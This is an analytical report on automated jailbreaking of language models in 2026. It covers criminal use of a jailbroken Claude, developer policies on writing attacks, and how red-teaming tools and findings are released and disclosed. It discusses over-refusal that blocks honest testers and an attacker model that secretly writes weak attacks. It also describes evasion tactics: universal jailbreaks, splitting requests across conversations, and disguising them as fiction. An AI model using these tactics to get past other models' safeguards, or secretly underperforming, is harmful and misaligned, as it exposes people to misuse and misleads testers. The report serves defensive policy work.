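- The only defence was adversarial training, with no filters, monitoring or bans. Howe and colleagues also say that more efficient ways of generating training examples could favour the defender.
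- The team did test chatbots on StrongREJECT's forbidden prompts, and the larger ones resisted better. But they didn't measure the balance between attack and defence on that task.

The comparison is also between a one-off cost and a repeated one. A developer pays for a round of training once, while the attacker in this study had to search again for every piece of text. A defender could therefore do worse by this measure and still spend less than all the attackers combined. A universal jailbreak would remove much of that benefit, because attackers could reuse it instead of searching again.

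The defence also depended on where the attack string appeared. In training, the strings came at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was placed 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that training protects a model only against the kinds of attack it was trained on, and only if those attacks keep adapting to the model. This supports OpenAI's choice to train its models against GPT-Red instead of a fixed list of attacks, and explains why attackers keep looking for ones unlike those GPT-Red would write.

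### Misuse in 2026

#### A hacking tool built on Claude

Cato Networks, a security company, followed a criminal who went from explaining jailbreaks to selling a product in under three months. According to Mascellino, someone using the name Trim posted six techniques for getting past Claude's safeguards on a Russian-language forum on 31 March. Trim claimed that one of them worked in 90% of attempts. By 21 June, Trim was advertising AI Pentest Checker, which looks for weaknesses in websites and writes a report. ("Pentest" is short for penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system.)

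The tool combined jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim had also recommended other models to use when Claude refused. This fits the argument that attackers will switch to a weaker target, although Trim evidently thought Claude was good enough to be worth jailbreaking. The performance figures come from someone selling a product, so they are weak evidence of how well the tool worked.

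#### Open models and resold access

In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using agent software that security teams had originally designed for testing their own systems. The NCSC attributed the low cost to this software's combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a program use a company's model directly.)

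Open models remove the risk of detection by a model's developer, and resellers make it cheaper to replace an account. The cost formula's reassuring $41.40 doesn't apply in either case.

The attackers mostly used familiar methods, but faster. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity. Even so, Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

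Attackers don't seem to need elaborate jailbreaks. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said at a conference that the safeguards on older models are easy to overcome, and that many attackers start a new session and try again. Johnson also describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

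#### Anthropic holds back new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a separate delay in training the company's next model.

The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider its current filters good enough for more capable models. Only a developer can keep a model from attackers by not selling it, but this also keeps the model from legitimate customers, and it doesn't affect models that are already available or those of other companies. The pause is much weaker evidence of how often people misuse Claude, because a company can hold back a model to prevent misuse that hasn't happened yet.

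### Are attackers using models to write jailbreaks?

This evidence shows attackers using jailbroken models and models with weak safeguards, but none of it shows them using one model to write jailbreaks for another. Trim used a jailbroken model to look for weaknesses in websites, and Mascellino doesn't say how Trim devised the techniques. The attackers in the NCSC's report used agents to break into computer systems, which doesn't require getting past another model's refusals. Anthropic's pause concerns misuse in general.

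One possible reason is that automated jailbreaking isn't yet worth the trouble. Someone who can download a capable open model, or get an older one to comply by retrying, has little need for a program like PAIR. Attackers would have more reason to use one if a task required a well-defended commercial model and retrying stopped working.

It may also be happening without anyone outside being able to tell. A jailbreak written by a model can look just like one written by a person. If the attacker model runs on private hardware, the company that owns the target sees only the finished messages, and a jailbreak already tested elsewhere may take just one or two of them.

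## Should a model refuse to write attacks on other models?

Training a model not to give dangerous answers doesn't settle whether it should help people get them from another model. A finished jailbreak seldom shows whether a model wrote it, but if the attacker model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see the request for the attack and the model can refuse it.

### Five kinds of request

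If a student asks how PAIR works, the model can judge the request by what its answer would reveal, and the answer would mostly repeat a published paper. The model can't verify that the person is a student, but that hardly matters because anyone can read the paper.

The engineer at the online shop wants attacks on the shop's own bot. The model can see whatever the engineer provides, such as the bot's instructions or the address of a test server. A coding agent working inside the shop's private code has better evidence that the engineer works there, because most outsiders couldn't get in, although someone who had stolen the code could show it the same files. The shop probably rents the underlying model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The shop can let anyone test the rule it wrote about staff discounts, but it can't give permission on the developer's behalf to attack the model's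 refusals about weapons.

If a researcher asks for help attacking an open-weight model on a university computer, an agent that can read the code can usually confirm which model it targets, and the experiment doesn't put anyone else's service at risk. But the agent can't know where the attacks will be used afterwards, and attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others.

Another user asks for a general jailbreak, with a blank where the harmful goal would go. The request shows that the user wants something reusable, but not what for. A universal jailbreak is far more useful to an attacker than a prompt that achieves one goal, even though the request looks milder than one that mentions a weapon.

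Suppose a user asks a model for a message that will get another company's chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model can see both the target and the goal, but it can't be sure that the user is malicious, because safety researchers often use such goals. FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks used 360 of them. An attacker who expects a refusal can also leave out the goal and ask for a general jailbreak.

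Attackers can also split the work across several conversations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. A model answering one message can't do this, so some of the judgement has to happen outside the model.

### The case for refusing

People write jailbreaks slowly, while AutoRISE found 579 in one run for $41.07. If a model refuses to write attacks, malicious users lose that speed, but so do honest testers. Either group can also switch models, because the software around the attacker model works with any model that will write attacks. Speed is therefore a reason to refuse only if the refusing model would be hard to replace.

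Universal jailbreaks give a model a stronger reason to refuse. Developers usually weigh the harm that a single answer could do, but one answer containing a universal jailbreak could be used to get thousands of harmful answers from the target. Defenders want to find these jailbreaks for the same reason, and OpenAI offers $50,000 for one. A model that refuses to help hinders the people this bounty is meant to attract. But the benefit depends on the finder reporting the jailbreak, and the model can't check whether they will.

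Users can also lie about having permission. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who ask for an attack is malicious, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose too that 60% of honest testers say they have permission, and that 90% of attackers do, because they expect to need an excuse. The odds that someone who makes this claim is an attacker are

(1 / 99) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1 / 66

The claim has raised the chance that the user is an attacker from 1% to about 1.5%. Evidence that is hard to fake works much better. If half of the testers but only 1% of the attackers can sign in through a verified company account, the odds for someone who does so are

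(1 / 99) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 1 / 4,950

Developers already let models accept unproven claims when less is at stake. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who claims to run a small shop and asks about common shoplifting methods (OpenAI, 2025). The model should describe the methods without giving detailed instructions, even though a thief could tell the same story. OpenAI treats any misuse of the answer as grounds for action against the user's account. The ease of lying is therefore a stronger reason to ask for better evidence when an attack could do serious harm than to turn away an engineer worried about discount codes.

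### The case against refusing

Defenders need attacks to train and test their models. OpenAI has GPT-Red for this, but a small company probably depends on whatever model it can rent or download. If every commercial model refused to write attacks, the largest developers would lose little, while everyone else would have to use open-weight models or hire a specialist. Developers could make exceptions for defenders they have vetted, as they already do in cybersecurity, but how much this would help depends on how many small companies and independent researchers can pass the vetting.

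The most common objection to refusals is that an attacker can use a different model. DeepSeek-R1, the best attacking model in Hagendorff's experiment, was open-weight, and so were all of Franco's attacking models. Not every substitute is as good, however. In the Claudini study, Kimi K2.6 could have replaced Claude Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.1 could not.

Panfilov's curve gives a rough idea of how much an attacker loses by switching to a weaker model. In the earlier example with Llama 3.3 70B, moving one unit down the capability gap cut the predicted success rate from 77% to 42%, so the weaker attacker model would succeed a little over half as often as the stronger one.

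The proportional loss would be greater against a better-defended target. The same one-unit drop divides the odds of success by about 4.7 (*e* to the power 1.54), whatever the attacker's initial success rate. If the stronger model achieved 5% of goals against another target with the same slope, the weaker one would achieve about 1.1%, less than a quarter as many. Refusals would then help most where the target already has strong defences. That conclusion is tentative, because the curve fitted the most capable targets poorly and an attacker could make up some of the loss with extra attempts.

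Refusals may also mainly affect honest people. An honest engineer will probably describe the work as red teaming, while an attacker can disguise it as fiction or office correspondence. Kritz and colleagues found that people could persuade most refusal-trained models to attack others, so a determined attacker has a good chance of getting past a refusal. But many attackers aren't determined, and a refusal might stop someone who is merely curious. It also forces others to spend time and send more messages that the company could notice.

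Honest testers can also switch models, so a refusal hinders both testers and attackers only slightly if the substitute is just as good, and much more if it is much worse. The availability of willing open-weight models therefore weakens both the case for refusing and the objection that refusals hinder testers. Attackers can probably switch more easily than testers, whose companies may not let them send private code to an unfamiliar provider.

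### What the developers' rules cover

#### OpenAI

Several rules in the October 2025 Model Spec are relevant to writing attacks, although none mentions attacks on other models. Under these rules, the model should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context. When the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, it should assume the best and help. It should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse.

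Under these rules, a model should refuse a user who wants to get nerve-agent instructions out of another chatbot, but it may well help one who asks for a general jailbreak and gives no reason. The rules also ban asking about intentions, which is the most obvious way to tell testers from attackers, though the ban makes little difference because attackers could lie.

OpenAI makes an exception for transforming text that the user supplies, so a model may translate, paraphrase or encode content it would refuse to write itself. The reasoning is that the user already has the text, so a translation adds little risk. That reasoning fails when the text is a harmful request meant for another model. The requests that Yong and colleagues translated contained no dangerous information in either language and were useful only for the answers GPT-4 might give. The exception doesn't cover actions, so it wouldn't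 excuse an agent that also sent the translated request to someone else's chatbot.

The model also may not supply new dangerous information for research, even for a good cause. For example, it may not write a sample nerve-agent recipe for a tester who wants to check a judge model. This rule restricts what the attacker model itself reveals, and a well-made attack prompt may reveal nothing dangerous.

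OpenAI released a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models need to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The October 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide.

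Two passages in the new version could affect attack writing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now tells its models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Read broadly, this would stop a GPT model from using another model to get an answer it would refuse to give itself. OpenAI may have meant only that an agent shouldn't hand a forbidden step to another agent. Under the second passage, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Simply calling an attack a simulation therefore doesn't give the model a reason to ignore what the attack could do to a working system.

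These are descriptions of intended behaviour. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closer to addressing attacks on other companies' models. It prohibits using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A separate clause prohibits jailbreaking or prompt injection against Anthropic's own products without the company's permission. The policy's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

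Anthropic allows security research on systems that users own or have the owner's permission to test, or that a bug bounty covers. But this exemption is in the section on breaking into computer systems, while the clause about other companies' guardrails is in the section on fraud and abuse, which has no exemption for research. Someone with OpenAI's permission to test GPT-5.6 could argue that they aren't circumventing anything. An independent researcher without permission would find that harder to argue, however good their reasons.

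The policy doesn't mention open-weight models, and a model running on a researcher's own computer isn't obviously a "platform or service". Explaining a published method doesn't seem to break any rule either.

If the shop's bot runs on Claude, the shop's engineer can probably test the discount rule freely, because the shop wrote it, but needs Anthropic's permission to test Claude's refusals about weapons. Anthropic also prohibits using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without its permission. The examples it gives are scraping and distillation, but the wording is broad enough to cover an engineer who retrains a different model on attacks that Claude has written, which is a basic step in the defensive cycle.

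A usage policy governs customers, so it doesn't show what the model will do. Anthropic can warn, restrict or ban people who break the rules, but a request that breaks them may still get an answer. A request that follows the rules can also be blocked, and Anthropic tells customers that a blocked request isn't in itself a sign that they did anything wrong.

Anthropic relies on a different document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for the model's own conduct. It describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, including being exceptionally helpful while also honest and thoughtful. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules. A model trained for character has more room to treat the five kinds of request differently, but its decisions are harder for users to predict.

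*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it is not helping fully, instead of secretly doing worse work. Claude can act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and needn't give its reasons. This is especially useful for red teaming, because an attacker model that secretly wrote weak attacks would make the target look safer than it was. If the model refuses openly, the tester at least knows to find another attacker.

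### Comparing the options

#### Refusing every request

A false claim of permission wouldn't get past a blanket rule, but the model would still have to recognise attacks, which can look like role play or a customer complaint. Looking only for words such as "jailbreak" would mostly stop people who were open about what they were doing, while a model that refused anything that might work as an attack would turn away some novelists and writers of call-centre training scripts.

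#### Judging by context

A model can instead weigh the goal, the target and any evidence of permission. This would let it help the shop's engineer and refuse someone attacking a stranger's bot. However, attackers can invent context and adjust it until the model agrees. Evidence from the model's surroundings, such as access to a private test system, is more reliable than the user's description.

#### Refusing dangerous goals only

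Safety-trained models already have to recognise requests about weapons and serious crime, so they could apply the same judgement to the goal of an attack. Most tests of company rules, such as the one on discount codes, could then go ahead. However, an attacker can get around this by asking for a general jailbreak and adding the goal later.

Refusing by topic also works badly for prompt injection. The harm comes from forwarding an email or cancelling an order for someone who didn't ask for it, and neither action is a dangerous topic. The attack's wording may also not show whether the victim is a test account.

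#### Verified access

Cybersecurity provides a precedent, because people who find weaknesses in software for its owners need much of the same help as criminals. OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May, users got different amounts of help depending on their status, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026) explains:

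| User | Help with exploiting a vulnerable website |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | A refusal, or advice on fixing the weakness |
| Member of Trusted Access | A technical description of the attack and sample malware, without a check that it works |
| User of GPT-5.5-Cyber | An attack plan and a simulated attack to confirm that it works |

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a limited number of people who protect critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and extra monitoring for misuse. In August, the company began offering approved defenders two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for explicitly authorised tests, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a similar one for the life sciences, which let users apply for adjusted safeguards.

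A programme for jailbreak research could work similarly. The ordinary model would explain published methods and help with mild tests, while verified users could ask for universal jailbreaks. Verification also raises *A*, the price of a replacement account in the earlier cost formula, because a banned user can't easily get another approved account.

Permission to test would be harder to establish for AI models than for websites. A company can usually show that it controls a website and can sign a contract setting out what a tester may do. A researcher comparing four developers' chatbots would need permission from all four. If the researcher used Claude as the attacker, Anthropic would also decide who may use its model to look for faults in its competitors' products, or in its own. An independent body could review applications instead, but it would need enough staff to process them quickly.

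Verified users can misuse their access or lose control of their accounts. Resellers already offer access to Claude for a few dollars, so a programme that checked people only once would be easy to abuse.

#### A separate attacker model

A developer can train its public model to refuse and keep a specialised attacker for its own tests, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The attacker doesn't need to make difficult judgements about strangers, because the developer controls who uses it and which systems it attacks. It may also be better at attacking models, as GPT-Red was when OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5.

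A separate attacker model solves the developer's problem, but outside testers can't use it unless the developer offers it as a service. It is also a valuable target for theft, because the thief would get a model that is good at breaking other models and wouldn't refuse to do it.

### How many testers does a refusal block?

A calculation with invented numbers can show what a developer gives up under each rule. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask a model to write attacks, and 100 of them are malicious. The number of honest testers blocked for each attacker stopped is

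testers refused / (attackers refused × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the share of refused attackers who switch to another model that works just as well.

In a hypothetical case, a model that refuses requests stating a dangerous goal would turn away 50% of attackers and 3% of testers. The other attackers would leave their goal out. A model that judges requests by context would refuse 80% of attackers and 20% of testers. A model that helps only verified users would refuse 98% of attackers and 40% of testers, because a few attackers would get in with false papers or borrowed accounts and some testers can't get approval.

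| Rule | Attackers refused | Testers refused | Blocked per attacker stopped, if none switch | If half switch | If 90% switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous goals | 50 | 297 | 6 | 12 | 59 |
| Judge by context | 80 | 1,980 | 25 | 50 | 248 |
| Help verified users only | 98 | 3,960 | 40 | 81 | 404 |
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 198 | 990 |

The averages make the stricter rules look better than they are. Moving from the rule about dangerous goals to judging by context would mean refusing 30 more attackers and 1,683 more testers, or 56 testers for each extra attacker. Moving from verified access to a blanket refusal would mean refusing only two more attackers, and 2,970 more testers for each of them. All these figures assume that nobody switches.

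A developer can also combine rules by refusing requests with dangerous goals unless the user is verified. This would refuse about 119 testers and 49 attackers, or 2.4 testers for each attacker. Half of the attackers would still get help, mostly by asking for general attacks.

The result depends heavily on the share of people who are attackers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were attackers, rather than 100, judging by context would block about 2 testers per attacker stopped, rather than 25. Developers could estimate this share from their own traffic, but only roughly, because they would count undetected attackers as testers.

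If testers also switch, the number blocked is the number refused multiplied by the share who don't switch. When 90% of both groups switch, judging by context blocks 198 testers and stops 8 attackers, the same ratio as when nobody switches. Refusing blocks more testers per attacker stopped only if attackers can switch more easily than testers.

Attackers who switch to a weaker model may also keep only some of their successes. In the example based on Panfilov's curve, an attacker who switched kept about 55% of their successes against Llama 3.3 70B and about 22% against the better-defended target. Even if every attacker switched, a refusal would therefore prevent as many successes as if *s* were 0.55 or 0.22. If attackers mostly target well-defended models, the left columns of the table are more realistic.

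To measure the refusal rates, researchers would need to send the same model matched requests from testers and attackers. Existing results come from very different set-ups, and the share of models that refused ranges from most to none.

Whether any of these ratios is acceptable depends on the harm at stake. Suppose each blocked tester loses $100 worth of time, and half of the refused attackers switch. Judging by context, instead of refusing only dangerous goals, would cost about $11,200 for each extra attacker stopped. That is far too much to pay to protect a staff discount, but very little to prevent a serious attempt at a chemical weapon. Extra checks are easiest to justify for requests for a general jailbreak, because people who want a weapon and know they will be refused have good reason to ask for one. A request like the shop engineer's, to test one bot for one harmless secret, should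 rarely need them.

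## How should red-teaming tools and findings be released?

A model's refusals only affect people who still need help writing an attack. A tester who already has an attack must decide who else should get it. If the engineer at the online shop published the program that got the discount code, other shops could test their bots with it, but bargain hunters could also run it against those shops. Security researchers call such tools and findings "dual use" because they serve both defence and misuse.

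### What each kind of release gives a misuser

Of the tools and findings that could be released, a trained attacker model such as GPT-Red would probably help misusers most. It takes little skill to use and works on new targets, and few misusers could afford to train their own. Once its weights were public, nobody could withdraw them.

A search method such as PAIR is less complete, because the user has to supply an attacker model, a judge and the money for queries. But it can become more dangerous over time, because anyone can run a program from 2023 with a newer, stronger open-weight attacker.

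A list of working prompts takes the least skill to use, because the user only has to copy them. Many prompts are unreliable, as AutoRISE's were when its creators sent them again, but a universal jailbreak works reliably.

Publishing attack success rates probably helps defenders more than misusers. The rates don't reveal the attacks themselves, though they can show a misuser which model is weakest, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does with Grok 4.5. But a misuser could find that out by trying a few models, while a business choosing a supplier can't easily send weapons requests to four companies without breaking their rules.

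### Why a jailbreak can outlast its disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can often report it privately, wait for a patch and then publish. The patch stops the attack from working on any system where it is installed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

A model has no single faulty line of code to correct, and further training or a new filter may miss variations of a reported attack or block harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

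A fix for one wording of a jailbreak may not block the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they built a new version of each published jailbreak around the same mechanism.

Disclosure can still have lasting benefits. 0DIN, a security company that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and at least 11 worked on the newer Fable 5. The true figure for Fable 5 may be higher, because 0DIN had at most three days to test it before Anthropic suspended access. But the drop suggests that developers can block many known attacks, even if a few still work.

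Some attacks may keep working for a long time. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned about techniques that worked on several companies' chatbots. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's claim that a jailbreak with the same name as one of them still worked on Claude shortly before Anthropic went public. The researcher used the same prompts from an earlier report that Anthropic had marked "resolved". This is one person's account, but it shows why a finder might want to check a fix independently.

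Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for one of those copies works for as long as someone uses that copy.

### Four decisions from 2026

Four cases from 2026 show how differently organisations handle attacks and findings.

| Case | What the public received | What the public did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Claudini | The testing code and all the attacks the agents discovered | None of the discovered attacks were held back |
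| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Results, costs, the test design and general descriptions of techniques | Details that would help someone reproduce the successful jailbreaks |
| GPT-Red | An outline of its training, examples and test results | The model |
| The Fable 5 bypass | Anthropic's account of what it achieved and how the company responded | The working prompts |

#### Claudini

*Claudini* argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that withholding them helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. It also argues that the potential for serious misuse is low, because the attacks need the target's weights and aren't dramatically stronger than earlier ones.

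The first argument supports publishing a flaw more strongly than publishing a program that finds flaws, because the program also makes the next flaw easier to find. The second argument is convincing for jailbreaks, because someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so a better jailbreak adds little.

That argument is less convincing for prompt injection. A small company may run an open-weight model as its email assistant, and an attacker can download the same model and use Claudini's code to prepare an attack. The code also gives defence designers a demanding test. The Claudini paper proposes that surviving agent-led attacks of this kind should be the minimum requirement for a new defence, and a university group could hardly run such attacks without public code.

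#### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can also request it by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

The public version still helps a small company choose a model, and it recommends defences such as separate filters for prompts and answers. But the company can't rerun the successful attacks on its own product, and its engineer doesn't obviously belong to any of the groups that can ask for the unpublished material.

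#### GPT-Red

OpenAI explains in *GPT-Red* that it keeps the attacker separate from the models it sells so that malicious users can't get the abilities the attacker learned in training. Other companies benefit only by using the models that GPT-Red helped to harden. They can't test their own agents with it, and outside researchers can't check how it beat human testers so easily. Withholding GPT-Red also gives OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, whether or not that influenced the decision.

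#### The Fable 5 bypass

The Amazon finding caused far more disruption than the other three cases. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

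According to Anthropic, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but comparing the result with what other models can do is the right test. Without that comparison, readers can learn little about the danger from a report that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards.

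Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else obtain it?

Because of the last question, a jailbreak gets a higher severity score once it is available online. Anthropic has asked outside experts to criticise the draft.

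### Tools that anyone can download

Another release adds less risk if misusers can already download something similar. Three widely used open tools automate much of the work.

Microsoft's PyRIT connects an attacker model, a target and a judge. It can disguise prompts and run published multi-turn methods such as Crescendo. NVIDIA's garak sends a library of known attacks to a model and reports which ones succeed. Promptfoo lets developers describe their application, generates attacks to suit it and repeats the tests whenever the application changes.

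Microsoft and promptfoo's developers released their tools under the MIT licence, and garak uses the Apache licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the software without proving that they own the target. OpenAI has since bought promptfoo, according to Constantin's article on GPT-Red. The MIT licence lets other people keep developing the versions already published, whatever OpenAI does with the project.

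With these tools, the shop's engineer could start testing without writing an attack program, although tests that use an attacker model would still need a model willing to help. The tools would save a misuser the same work. Publishing another such program therefore changes less than publishing a trained attacker or a new universal jailbreak would.

Promptfoo also keeps a public database of attacks from research papers. One entry, *Universal Prompt Disables Guardrails* (2025), lists 32 models on which a paper evaluated a single prompt. Promptfoo assigned the entry's reference number itself. Jailbreaks generally have no equivalent of the shared CVE numbers that let companies confirm they are discussing the same software flaw.

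### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to keep it from misusers can try telling the developer first, but this can be hard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

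In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of weapons-related jailbreaks through bounty programmes, but only from approved participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a Google model may not be free to warn Google.

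Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it doesn't pay submitters. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the criticism and the proposed remedies come partly from an interested party. But Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept reports without requiring permanent confidentiality.

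#### When should a finder go public?

In software security, people who find a flaw often give the company a few months to fix it before they publish it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the few people who already know a jailbreak use it twice a week. Publishing it raises this to 50 uses a week but gets the developer to fix it within a week, for a total of 50 uses. If the finder reports it privately and the fix takes 12 weeks, the total is 24. If the developer ignores the report, the total passes 50 after 25 weeks and keeps rising, so a private report needs a deadline.

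That reasoning assumes a complete fix. If the fix stops only the published wording, and variations allow five uses a week from then on, publishing now does more harm than an ignored private report, however long the finder waits. The finder can still pressure the developer by announcing what the jailbreak achieves without releasing the prompts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend letting agreements keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allowing finders to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.

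#### A shared clearing house

One proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process. Developers can still choose whether to respond.

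Automated attacks could easily overwhelm a clearing house for jailbreaks. At half an hour each, checking the 579 jailbreaks that AutoRISE found in one run would take one person about seven working weeks. Software already has this problem. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, reports that the main US vulnerability database had more than 27,000 entries waiting for analysis at the end of 2025. A clearing house would need to group near-duplicates and concentrate on universal or severe jailbreaks.

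Companies may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. When the security firm Wiz reported a related weakness in six AI coding assistants, Amazon and Cursor fixed theirs and assigned CVE numbers. Anthropic disputed that the weakness was a vulnerability, although the company had already added relevant warnings to its product. People who report flaws could cite a shared grading standard in such disputes.

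### Legal protection for testers

A tester can lose an account for breaking a company's terms even when the test is legal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that promises to protect security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop people who misuse models from claiming the same protection, developers could let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposed standard report forms and a way to send findings to every affected company.

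These proposals address the companies' own rules, while the law differs from place to place.

#### United States

Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, depends on whether someone had authorisation to use a computer. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers.

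Amazon's pending lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity could affect automated testing. It concerns software agents that log in with customers' own passwords, which Amazon forbids. *Policy Pulse* reports that the legal scholar Orin Kerr would treat an agent as standing in for the account holder, though he considers the question unsettled. An attacker model that uses its owner's account to test a chatbot is in a similar position.

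Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections, though the government reconsiders exemptions every three years. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on generative AI, largely because it attributed the researchers' difficulties to the platforms' own controls rather than to copyright law. Petitions for the next round were due in August 2026.

From 2028, Illinois will instead require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have yearly independent safety audits. This will give the chosen auditors access, but it doesn't protect an outsider who finds a jailbreak.

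#### European Union

Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, with the first report due within 24 hours. This duty does not give the person who found the flaw a general right to test.

National disclosure rules are largely based on NIS2, a separate cybersecurity directive. In July the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for not fully adopting it. A tester's legal position can therefore depend on the country.

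#### United Kingdom

British researchers have asked for a defence to charges under the Computer Misuse Act. By July 2026 the government had not set a date for introducing one. Campaigners called the version under discussion narrow because it would not cover bug-bounty hunting or writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, dealt with a different law.

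### What helps defenders without a large laboratory?

Open release is the most useful option for a shop's engineer, who can download a tool and test the shop's bot the same day. A student in a country with no AI safety institute can also download and use it. Criminals get the tool too, but the extra harm from releasing a general search program is probably small, because PyRIT and similar tools are already public. Releasing the program with harmless test goals would offer little protection, since a user can replace them by changing one line.

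Staged release suits universal jailbreaks better. The developer gets time to respond before anyone else learns about the weakness, and the fix then protects every business that rents the model. Small defenders benefit without seeing the prompts, but they need a public description afterwards so that they can judge the supplier and ask whether the fix has held. For open-weight models, a delay is useful only if the developer can produce a fix for users to install.

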